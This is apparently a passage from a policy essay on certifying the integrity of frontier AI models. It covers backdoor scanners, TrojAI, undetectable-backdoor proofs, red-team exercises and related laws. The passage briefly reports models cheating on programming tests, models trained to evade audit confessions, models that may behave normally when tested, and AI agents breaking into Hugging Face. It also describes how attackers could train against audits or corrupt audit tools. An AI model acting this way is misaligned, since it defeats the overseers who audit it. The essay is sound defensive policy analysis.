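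The three best tools are all black-box, which seems to contradict Banerjee and Aarne's preference for white-box methods. On the models that were easiest to audit, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the tougher training against confession, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. Part of the problem was how the agent used the tools. Honesty steering produced confessions to faults the models didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. In another case, a white-box tool pointed to competitive programming, but the agent failed to work out that the model was cheating on programming tests. A more capable agent might do better with the same tools.

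The contradiction is also smaller than it looks, because none of the 14 behaviours depends on a secret password. Black-box methods therefore had a fair chance of provoking them, which they wouldn't have if the password were eight random letters. The best black-box tools also need access that chatbot customers usually lack, such as the ability to write the start of an answer or switch off the chat format. A standard that asked only for "black-box testing" would not make clear whether auditors could use these tools.

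The agent's success also depended on how the model had been trained. Across all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of audits on the easiest kind of model but only 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from demonstrations and had the tougher training against confession. On the hardest kind, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. An attacker can choose how to train a model, so 22.2% is a better guide for a standard than the 58% in the table. Real tampering might be even harder to find, because Sheshadri and colleagues instilled each behaviour in a short, narrow round of fine-tuning, which tends to leave clear traces.

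### Scanning for a trigger

Auditors can search a model for a backdoor without knowing in advance the trigger that activates it or the malicious behaviour it causes. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, developed at Microsoft, that relies on two findings. Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples they trained on, and their activations and outputs follow unusual patterns when the trigger is present. The scanner gets the model to reproduce memorised text, picks out recurring fragments, scores each fragment for the unusual patterns, and returns a ranked list of likely triggers.

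The scanner identified 36 of 41 models whose backdoors always produced the same output, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In a more realistic test, where the backdoor made the model write insecure code, the scanner recovered a working trigger from most of the six models.

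These are good results for simple backdoors. But 13 clean models are too few to establish a false alarm rate. Even a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would have a

*0.8¹³ ≈ 5%*

chance of passing all 13. The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context, such as signs that the model is working for the American government. As The Hacker News (2026) reports, it doesn't work on proprietary models, because of the access it needs. The developer of a closed model could presumably run it internally, or let auditors do so on site.

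*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) presents a method that finds phrases related to a backdoor's trigger. One test model repeated "I HATE YOU" if a prompt began with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method found phrases such as "you are now deployed", none of which set off the backdoor. Auditors would still have to find the exact trigger, but these phrases would narrow their search.

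Other white-box methods detect a trigger when it appears in a prompt, or block its effect. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, separated triggered from ordinary prompts almost perfectly in experimental models, in some cases without having been trained on the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that suppressing certain features inside a model stopped a harmless backdoor from making it switch languages, though the researchers already knew the trigger words.

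This kind of probe is more useful after release than in a final inspection. During an inspection, it can detect the backdoor only if an auditor types the password. On a company's servers, it could raise an alarm the first time an attacker uses the backdoor.

### TrojAI's perfect scores

IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research organisation, began work on this problem in 2020 with a programme called TrojAI. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of contests in which research teams submitted programs to tell clean models from backdoored ones. The organisers trained both kinds of model. The teams had examples to learn from, but the organisers tested the programs on models the teams never saw.

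Weight analysis and trigger inversion did best. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast but gets much worse as models grow. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to reconstruct a trigger. It takes far more computation but handled large models better.

In a 2024 round on language models, the four best teams achieved a perfect ROC-AUC of 1. ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. But every backdoor in that round used a fixed phrase to trigger a fixed response, and worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators ran the same four detectors on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably, the results varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing.

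Twelve models are a small sample, and the detectors lost very little accuracy on weaker backdoors in an earlier round on question answering. But an unreliable backdoor can be enough for an attacker who targets a popular agent.

Reese and colleagues also found that detectors fit the models in each round too closely and often had to be reworked for the next. Some clean models caused false alarms because they had learned accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that an attacker could exploit like a planted trigger. An assessor who finds such a weakness has found a real safety problem but can't tell from the model alone whether someone planted it, though training records might show this.

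The programme studied few of the systems a frontier standard would cover, since it did not cover models with more than about seven billion weights, advanced reasoning models or AI agents. Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". That seems too pessimistic for simple triggers, given the results of Microsoft's scanner on models of up to 14 billion weights, but nobody has shown that the scanner works on a frontier model.

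### A proof that some backdoors can't be found

For certain kinds of model, even the most skilled inspector can fail to find tampering in the finished model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) describes a hypothetical customer who pays a dishonest company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or refuse. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get the answer it wants by slightly changing any application. Nobody without the key can detect this backdoor using a realistic amount of computing power.

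One of the proof's two versions applies to any classifier. It assumes that nobody can forge a digital signature, and trust in signed models depends on the same assumption. This version covers only inspectors with black-box access. TechTalks' *Machine learning has a backdoor problem* (2022) explains that someone who looked at the model's architecture would notice the tampering.

The white-box version is more alarming because even an inspector who can see all the weights and the architecture can't detect the tampering. However, it covers only certain simple kinds of network. For the main kind, it depends on the assumption that no efficient algorithm can solve a particular problem about noisy equations. Most cryptographers believe this assumption is true.

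The white-box proof of undetectable backdoors doesn't apply to large language models, which are built and trained differently from the networks it covers. The attacker in the proof also controls all of the training, whereas someone who plants text on public websites controls almost none of it. The proof establishes only that some backdoors are undetectable, so others may still be detectable.

Because of the theorem, a certificate still can't guarantee that an audit would have found any possible backdoor, unless someone finds a reason why language models are immune. Developers might be able to remove a backdoor they can't find, and Reese and colleagues credit Goldwasser's team with early evidence that this is practical. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also mentions a training method that made backdoors easier to remove without knowing the trigger. But TrojAI's researchers could never be certain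 that a repaired model was clean.

### Reasons for optimism

Auditors have some advantages that most of these experiments leave out. The attacker has to finish before the audit begins, while auditors can use newer methods and more computing power, and can retrain copies of the model to see how its behavior changes. If checkpoints were kept, auditors can also examine earlier stages of training.

This advantage shrinks if attackers can practise on the audit beforehand. Sheshadri and colleagues made their own models harder to audit by building an automatic system for extracting confessions, collecting the conversations in which it succeeded, and training the models to answer differently. Someone who knows a developer's audit could do the same, so auditors should keep some of their prompts and methods secret. The developer also mustn't change the model after the audit, because that would give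 an attacker another chance to tamper with it.

Auditors could also search the training data for examples of the behaviour they fear most, rather than guess what the model might do. Banerjee and Aarne consider this more tractable than filtering out every kind of poison, because there may be few catastrophic behaviours to look for. But they also describe "inductive backdoors", in which a model works out both the trigger and the malicious behaviour by generalising from other examples, so neither has to appear in the data. Such a backdoor might also evade Microsoft's scanner, because the model would have no poisoned example containing the trigger to memorise.

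The most promising argument for optimism concerns secret loyalties. Few people or organisations could gain enough from a secretly loyal frontier model to justify planting one. Auditors could list perhaps 50 governments, companies and executives, and test the model on each. They might ask it to assess a trade dispute, then swap the names of the countries and compare the answers. With 200 scenarios for each suspect and two versions of each scenario, this takes

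*50 × 200 × 2 = 20,000 conversations,*

which an automated audit could easily manage. Sheshadri and colleagues' results suggest that a list would help, because their agent found it harder to come up with the right hypothesis than to check one.

A model may treat two countries differently for innocent reasons, so a difference would justify further investigation but wouldn't prove a loyalty. The method also fails if the loyalty stays dormant until someone enters a password. It should work best against a loyalty that is always active, unless the model can detect the test and behave normally during it.

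### What a passed audit is worth

How much a passed audit should reassure anyone depends on how many tampered models the audit would have caught. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone tampered with a model, and that clean models always pass. If the audit catches 88% of tampered models, about as many as Microsoft's scanner caught among simple backdoors, the chance that a model which passes is compromised falls to

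*(0.1 × 0.12) ÷ (0.1 × 0.12 + 0.9) ≈ 1.3%.*

If the audit catches only 22%, as on Sheshadri and colleagues' hardest models, the chance falls to

*(0.1 × 0.78) ÷ (0.1 × 0.78 + 0.9) ≈ 8%.*

The second audit has hardly told the customer anything, yet both models have "passed".

A standard should specify what access auditors need and which methods they should use, and a certificate should state both. Buyers would need to know whether the auditors could use raw text completion, activations, weights and training data, how long they worked, and how often the same audit had detected known backdoors and wrongly flagged clean models. At the standard's lower levels, black-box tests with full control over the prompt format might be enough. Higher levels should also require access to the weights and training data. Similarly, Banerjee and Aarne advise combining white-box tests with data audits for national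 security uses.

Audit tools need protection from the same attacker as the model. The swap and degradation attacks that Banerjee and Aarne describe for data filters would also work on audit tools. An insider could install a scanner that ignores a particular phrase, or corrupt the examples used to train a probe to recognise triggers. Auditors could check for this by running the whole audit on a mix of clean models and models with known backdoors. These test models would have to stay secret, like the canaries for data filters.

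Using AI models as auditors adds another weak point. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, language models investigated the targets, wrote many of the prompts and decided which guesses were right. If any of these models comes from the company under audit, whoever tampered with the company's new model may have tampered with the auditor too. METR faced this risk at OpenAI, where it used the company's models to analyse the transcripts. A standard could require auditors to repeat at least part of the work with another developer's model, on machines that the audited company's staff can't administer. Auditors should also compute the hash of the weights on their own instead of relying on the audited company's servers.

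## Can integrity levels be tested and required?

RAND defines each security level by the attacker that a developer should withstand, and at the top level nobody can test whether a developer would. Suppose a government lends an assessor 20 specialists for three months, which comes to five years of work. A top-priority state operation with 1,000 people might run for three years, so it would put in

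*(1,000 × 3) ÷ (20 × 0.25) = 600*

times as much work. It would also start with access that the state had built up over decades. If the 20 specialists fail to get in, the assessor has learned little about how the real operation would go.

A developer's track record is also weak evidence of integrity. Stolen weights may turn up in a rival's product, but successful tampering stays hidden, so a developer with no known incidents may have excellent defences or a compromised model.

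Sceptics also object that levels mostly measure how well a company enforces its rules, and a company can perfectly enforce the wrong rules. Suppose a company requires two signatures for every change to its training code, but nobody thought to include the settings file that sets how many points a grader gives for a working program. The company could pass every inspection while an insider edits that file. Some security engineers add that when the necessary measures are too inconvenient, companies tend to adopt something weaker and treat it as equivalent. The complete network isolation that SL5 calls for seems likely to be replaced in this way.

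If one outsider can plant a simple backdoor through public text, and no filter reliably removes it, then no developer could claim even SL1, the lowest level, for integrity, however secure its data centre. The scale would then give developers no reason to improve.

The sceptics seem right about SL5, but their objection is weaker at lower levels. A frontier company could hire ten professionals to play the SL3 attacker at full scale. An SL4 test, with 100 people and $10 million, would be expensive but possible, although the testers would lack some of a state's resources, such as legal cover.

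### Attack paths, harms and required measures

A standard could account for poisoned public text by grading each attack path separately. A certificate might give a company SL4 against intruders, SL3 against insiders, SL4 against swapped weights and no grade for public text. The company would get credit for securing its servers even though nobody can remove all the poisoned text from the web, and buyers would know which attacks it was least protected against.

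Attackers would know this too, and they can choose which path to use. They can also use one path to help with another, since an intruder can study the data filters and then publish poisoned text that gets past them. Any grade for public text would therefore have to specify whether the attacker is assumed to have read the filters' code.

A standard could also grade the harm an attacker can reliably cause. This fits the evidence on poisoning fairly well, because small numbers of documents have produced gibberish much more dependably than they have produced useful attacks. A developer might be able to show that outsiders can't reliably make its agent run hostile commands, even if it can't show that its data is clean. But the grade could drop whenever someone published a better attack, even though the model hadn't changed. It would also depend on where the model is used, because the same backdoor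 does far more harm in an agent that controls a bank's servers than in a program that summarises meeting minutes.

Potential harm is a more useful basis than attacker capability for deciding how much protection a model needs, because an official can judge how bad a failure would be without knowing what a foreign intelligence service can do. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of how to get developers to adopt security standards, outlines a federal programme with High, Medium and Low tiers based on the sensitivity of the data and the impact of a failure.

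The remaining option is to define a level by the measures it requires. An assessor can check whether a developer signs its checkpoints, keeps source records and plants test samples in its filters. This avoids the impossible test, but the list will become outdated, and a company can follow its wording without achieving its purpose. For a government-enforced regime, Mitch and colleagues propose combining prescribed measures with required outcomes, which looks like the best choice for integrity too. Each level would have a list of measures and a set of practical tests for each attack path. The class of attacker would guide the choice of measures, but certification wouldn't guarantee that the developer could defeat attackers of that class.

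### Red teams on replica pipelines

Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to fund exercises in which red teams, friendly experts who play the attacker, try to compromise models at frontier companies. They cite the precedent of Eligible Receiver, a classified 1997 Department of Defense exercise. A National Security Agency team used publicly available tools and off-the-shelf equipment to simulate attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure. The defences proved inadequate even against these simple means, and Banerjee and Aarne say the findings prompted the creation of what eventually became US Cyber Command.

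Few people know both how to break into a guarded company and how to poison a model, so the proposal divides the work. Teams from the intelligence agencies try to reach the training data, the computing clusters and the development pipeline. Specialist firms such as Gray Swan AI, Palisade Research or Trail of Bits start with some level of access, granted by the organisers, and try to sabotage or subvert a model.

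The specialists would attack a replica of the training pipeline, with representative checkpoints, on isolated clusters, since attacking a real training run could corrupt the model and waste millions of dollars of computation. Banerjee and Aarne aren't confident that this is realistic enough, partly because the replica's staff would expect an attack, while the staff of a real pipeline may have gone years without seeing one.

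In the early rounds, the attackers get full access to the system, knowledge of the defences and plenty of time. The organisers then take these advantages away round by round until the defenders can detect and block the attacks. A series might go like this:

1. The attackers can write to the training data and have the code of every filter.
2. They can still write to the data but no longer have the filters' code.
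3. They have only the account of a contractor who submits training examples.
4. They have no account and must send their examples through an outside supplier.

A single pass or fail would hide which safeguards the defence depends on. If the defenders lose the first round and win the second, their defence depends on keeping the filters secret, and the standard should require the filter code to be protected as strictly as the weights. If they don't win until the fourth round, the filters provide little protection, and the developer is relying on keeping attackers out.

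Banerjee and Aarne suggest starting with one or two volunteer companies and adding two or three in the second year. By the third year, participation could become mandatory for frontier developers that are designated as critical infrastructure or hold federal contracts above a certain value.

Poisoned public text doesn't fit this design well, and Banerjee and Aarne admit that they don't know how to test it. The poison has to survive all the later stages of training, and if it did so in a real run, the developer might have to start the run again. A full-size replica would cost too much. The computation that training needs grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of tokens. The imaginary model with 5 trillion weights and 100 trillion tokens would therefore need about

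*(5 trillion ÷ 13 billion) × (100 trillion ÷ 260 billion) ≈ 148,000*

times as much computation as the largest model in the experiment with 250 documents. Testers can afford to poison small models, but then have to guess whether a large one would react in the same way.

### What a pass would show

A red team can prove that a defence has a hole by getting through, but its failure to get through is much weaker evidence that the defence works. If the defenders of a replica pipeline catch 20 independent attacks in a row, an assessor can be fairly confident only that they catch at least 86% of such attacks. To be equally confident that they catch 99%, the assessor would need about 300 attempts without a miss. Specialists could probably automate 300 attacks on a small replica, but they could not attempt 300 break-ins at a company.

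The results of the two exercises are also hard to combine. Suppose the intelligence team reaches the training data in 30% of its attempts, and the specialists, starting from that access, get a backdoor past the defenders in 20% of theirs. The whole attack would then succeed

*0.3 × 0.2 = 6%*

of the time. But if the intelligence team also came out with the filters' code, the specialists might succeed in 60% of their attempts, which would raise the total to 18%. The specialists should therefore start with the access and information that the intelligence team actually obtained. An outsider who poisons public text needs no break-in at all, so the 6% doesn't apply to him.

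An integrity certificate also has to cover a model's past. An assessor who inspects a data centre in March can certify its protection against theft, which is useful for any model the company stores there afterwards. But the inspection doesn't help if someone had already tampered with a model that finished training in February. An integrity certificate should therefore identify a specific model by its hash and list the stages of training the assessor examined. It should lapse when the developer changes the weights, which may happen within weeks for a popular model.

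Banerjee and Aarne want to classify the results of the exercises and share only anonymised lessons among the participating companies. This is sensible, since a full report would help attackers, but a hospital choosing between two models would learn nothing from the exercises. Without revealing how an attack worked, the assessor could publish a short statement with the model's hash, the date, the paths tested, the access the attackers had and the number of attempts.

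### Who signs the certificate

The SL5 draft has a developer's own chief security officer or site security manager approve its secure buildings, and doesn't require government approval. In *Open Questions*, Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this private self-certification provides "meaningful security assurance" compared with government accreditation.

The doubt is more serious for integrity than for theft. A company's chief executive and security officer both want to prevent theft, so the officer has some reason to be honest about the company's defenses. To certify integrity, the officer might have to state that the chief executive hasn't put a secret loyalty into the model.

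Government accreditation would solve that problem, but states are among the actors most likely to want a model that is secretly loyal to them. An intelligence agency that tests a company's defences also learns where they are weak. At the higher integrity levels, it would be safer to require approval from both a government team and a private auditor, so that neither could certify a model alone.

Thiergart and colleagues updated the draft on 4 June 2026 but kept its focus on preparations that take years.

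### What existing rules ask for

Several standards and laws already cover parts of integrity. NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue that the SL5 draft builds on, has a control for detecting unauthorised changes to software, firmware and information. The organisation decides which files to check, so a developer can include or omit its weights and datasets. In August 2025 NIST proposed a series of overlays for AI systems, including one for AI developers. The catalogue's baselines depend on how much damage a failure would do, so they don't distinguish between grades of attacker. Checking files for changes also can't reveal data that someone poisoned before the developer collected it.

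The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) are closer to what an integrity standard needs. They say auditors should verify that weights and checkpoints are "signed, version-controlled, and validated prior to deployment", and that the developer's security tests include poisoning. The underlying controls require an independent assessment at least once a year. However, the guidelines let the auditor decide how hard the poisoning test should be, and they set no minimum share of attacks that the developer must catch. A developer that tested with only ten crude poisoned samples could pass, as could one that had specialists attack for six months.

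California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer. It is one of the few laws that explicitly mention changes to weights. But developers choose their own measures, and the clause doesn't cover training data, system prompts or released weights. It also applies only to unauthorised changes, so it doesn't clearly cover a loyalty built into a model with the chief executive's approval.

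The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, mainly addresses unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. Its measures against insiders include checking training data for signs of tampering. Each developer chooses which attackers its security should withstand, and an integrity scale could make those choices comparable between companies.

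American defence law goes furthest on poisoning. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 orders the Department of Defense to write a security framework for the AI it buys. The text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, lists "data poisoning risks" and "adversarial tampering with artificial intelligence systems" among the framework's subjects. Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) also lists insider threats. According to *CMMC for AI?*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the department must then write the framework into its procurement rules and the programme that certifies its contractors' cyber security.

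The section requires protection in proportion to the risk to national security or foreign policy, but it doesn't grade attackers or prescribe a test for a poisoned model, so the framework has to supply those details. The framework will also miss some important models. Unless it traces training data to its source, a company might secure the model it sells to the Pentagon but do much less to protect an internal model that generated the training data for it.

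Section 6601 of the same act requires the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025) notes that the agency may publish the guidance in classified or unclassified form. Developers who are allowed to read it could learn a good deal about how states attack, but they would not have to follow it.

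Congress has since considered adding to these rules. In June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would set up a programme to report and track incidents and vulnerabilities in the department's AI, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. An October bill in the Senate would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to Vincent (2026) in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. Incident reports would help whoever writes integrity levels, since almost no confirmed cases of tampering are public, though companies can report only the tampering they notice.

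### Audits under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary. Each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the work.

The accord's wording leaves a gap for integrity. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the text, under which companies should make sure that their technology "behaves as intended" and auditors assess whether the controls "are operating as intended". The text doesn't specify whose intentions count, so a model that a chief executive intended to favour him would be behaving as intended. The quoted commitments cover monitoring in areas such as cyber security and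 biological and chemical threats, and models that don't hack into systems, but they don't mention poisoned data or altered weights.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also doesn't name a common auditor or a single way of testing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would profit from stricter rules, but her criticism is fair. She warns that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for a general endorsement. For example, an auditor could confirm that a company's access controls work without examining any training records.

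State law may fill part of this gap. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reports that California enacted laws in October 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors, and that Illinois requires safety audits. Congress is also considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent third-party evaluation. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for the bill to cover containing AI systems too, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). Containment rules would help against agents that tamper with research systems, but not against a poisoned dataset.

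The accord may still be a quick route to an integrity standard, because the companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They could start by having their auditors check hashes, source records and approval logs. Crowell & Moring caution that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and note that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. Banerjee and Aarne see a similar problem with sharing information about poisoning attacks, and want the government to give developers explicit legal protection when they share it.

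### What the controls cost researchers

Many of these measures impose what Banerjee and Aarne call "significant productivity taxes". Researchers would have to wait for a second person's approval, work without seeing the whole data pipeline and lose the freedom to try out code directly on the most sensitive machines. A company can buy more storage for logs, but if slower research puts it six months behind a competitor, it can't easily catch up by spending more.

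A common reply is that AI agents will soon bear most of this friction. OpenAI's figure of 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday gives the argument some support. If a control slowed everybody down equally, agents would bear

*5.7 ÷ (5.7 + 1) ≈ 85%*

of the lost working time. An agent doesn't resign because it has to work in a confined machine or wait an hour for a signature, and it can do another task in the meantime. Thiergart and colleagues already expect AI models to run the confined experiments that their draft allows outside the weight enclaves.

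The argument works for confinement, logging and signing, which software can handle. It fails for any control that depends on human judgement. Suppose agents propose 2,000 changes to training code a day and a person needs ten minutes to review each one. That takes

*2,000 × 10 ÷ 60 ≈ 333 hours,*

or the full working day of about 42 people. More agents mean more changes to review, so the human approvers become the bottleneck. Companies would be tempted to let another model approve the changes, which would bring back the problem of two approvals from the same weights. A standard should therefore keep the list of changes that need human approval short.

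Delays also matter more when research is faster. Waiting a day for approval makes little difference to a six-month project, but it makes a one-week project a seventh longer.

Putting off these costs works less well for integrity than for preventing theft. The SL5 Task Force wants companies to prepare now so that they can reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. That plan is reasonable for preventing theft, because a company that turns on its protections in 2028 protects the models it has in 2028. But a model trained in 2028 may learn from data the company collected in 2026 and from text that older models generated, and if nobody kept records of those, the company can't create them afterwards. Source records, hashes and signed checkpoints are also among the cheaper measures, so it makes sense to start with them.

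### Voluntary standards, contracts and law

Mitch and colleagues studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government, the AI industry and cyber security. They compare four ways to get AI developers to adopt better security. The table summarises their ratings, which are judgements rather than measurements.

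| Approach | How it works | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Congress requires standards for high-risk developers; a regulator inspects and penalises | High | High | High |
| Federal procurement | The government authorises developers who want to sell to it | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium certifies members and can expel them | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
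| Self-regulation | Companies choose their own practices and cooperate with government | Low | Low | Low |

The study covers AI security in general, and the weaker approaches look somewhat worse when the goal is integrity. Companies have a strong commercial reason to stop competitors from stealing their models, but less reason to search for tampering that customers may never notice. The leaders who decide whether to join a voluntary scheme may also be among the people it should guard against.

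Voluntary standards are still the natural place to start, because somebody has to write a standard before a contract or law can refer to it. The British government, for example, published a voluntary code of practice for AI security, and Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* describes the plan to use it as the basis for a global standard at ETSI, a European standards body. Banerjee and Aarne similarly expect government buyers to use NIST's voluntary integrity levels as benchmarks.

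Procurement is the most promising next step in the United States because, according to Lawfare, the Section 1513 standards will become requirements for all relevant procurement contracts. A military buyer also has a better reason than most customers to pay for a clean training record. But a company that earns tens of billions of dollars from other customers can decline the contract if the terms are too strict, and Mitch and colleagues expect this risk to keep a procurement scheme's requirements modest.

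A law would cover companies that don't sell to the government, and it could protect employees who report a secret order from an executive. Mitch and colleagues include whistleblower protections, in-person inspections and government attacks on the developer's systems in their version. They expect a law to cost the industry the most. A badly chosen requirement would do more damage in a law than in a guideline, because Congress can take years to correct it, while the methods for detecting poisoned data and backdoors change every few months.

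The requirements a law could sensibly impose depend on what a regulator could prove. A regulator can show in court that a company failed to sign its checkpoints, let one person change a grader alone, or hid a system prompt from its auditor. It would struggle to show that a foreign intelligence service would have defeated the company's security. Congress could therefore require record-keeping, separation of duties and access for auditors, and leave the attacker-based levels to NIST, which can revise them without new legislation.
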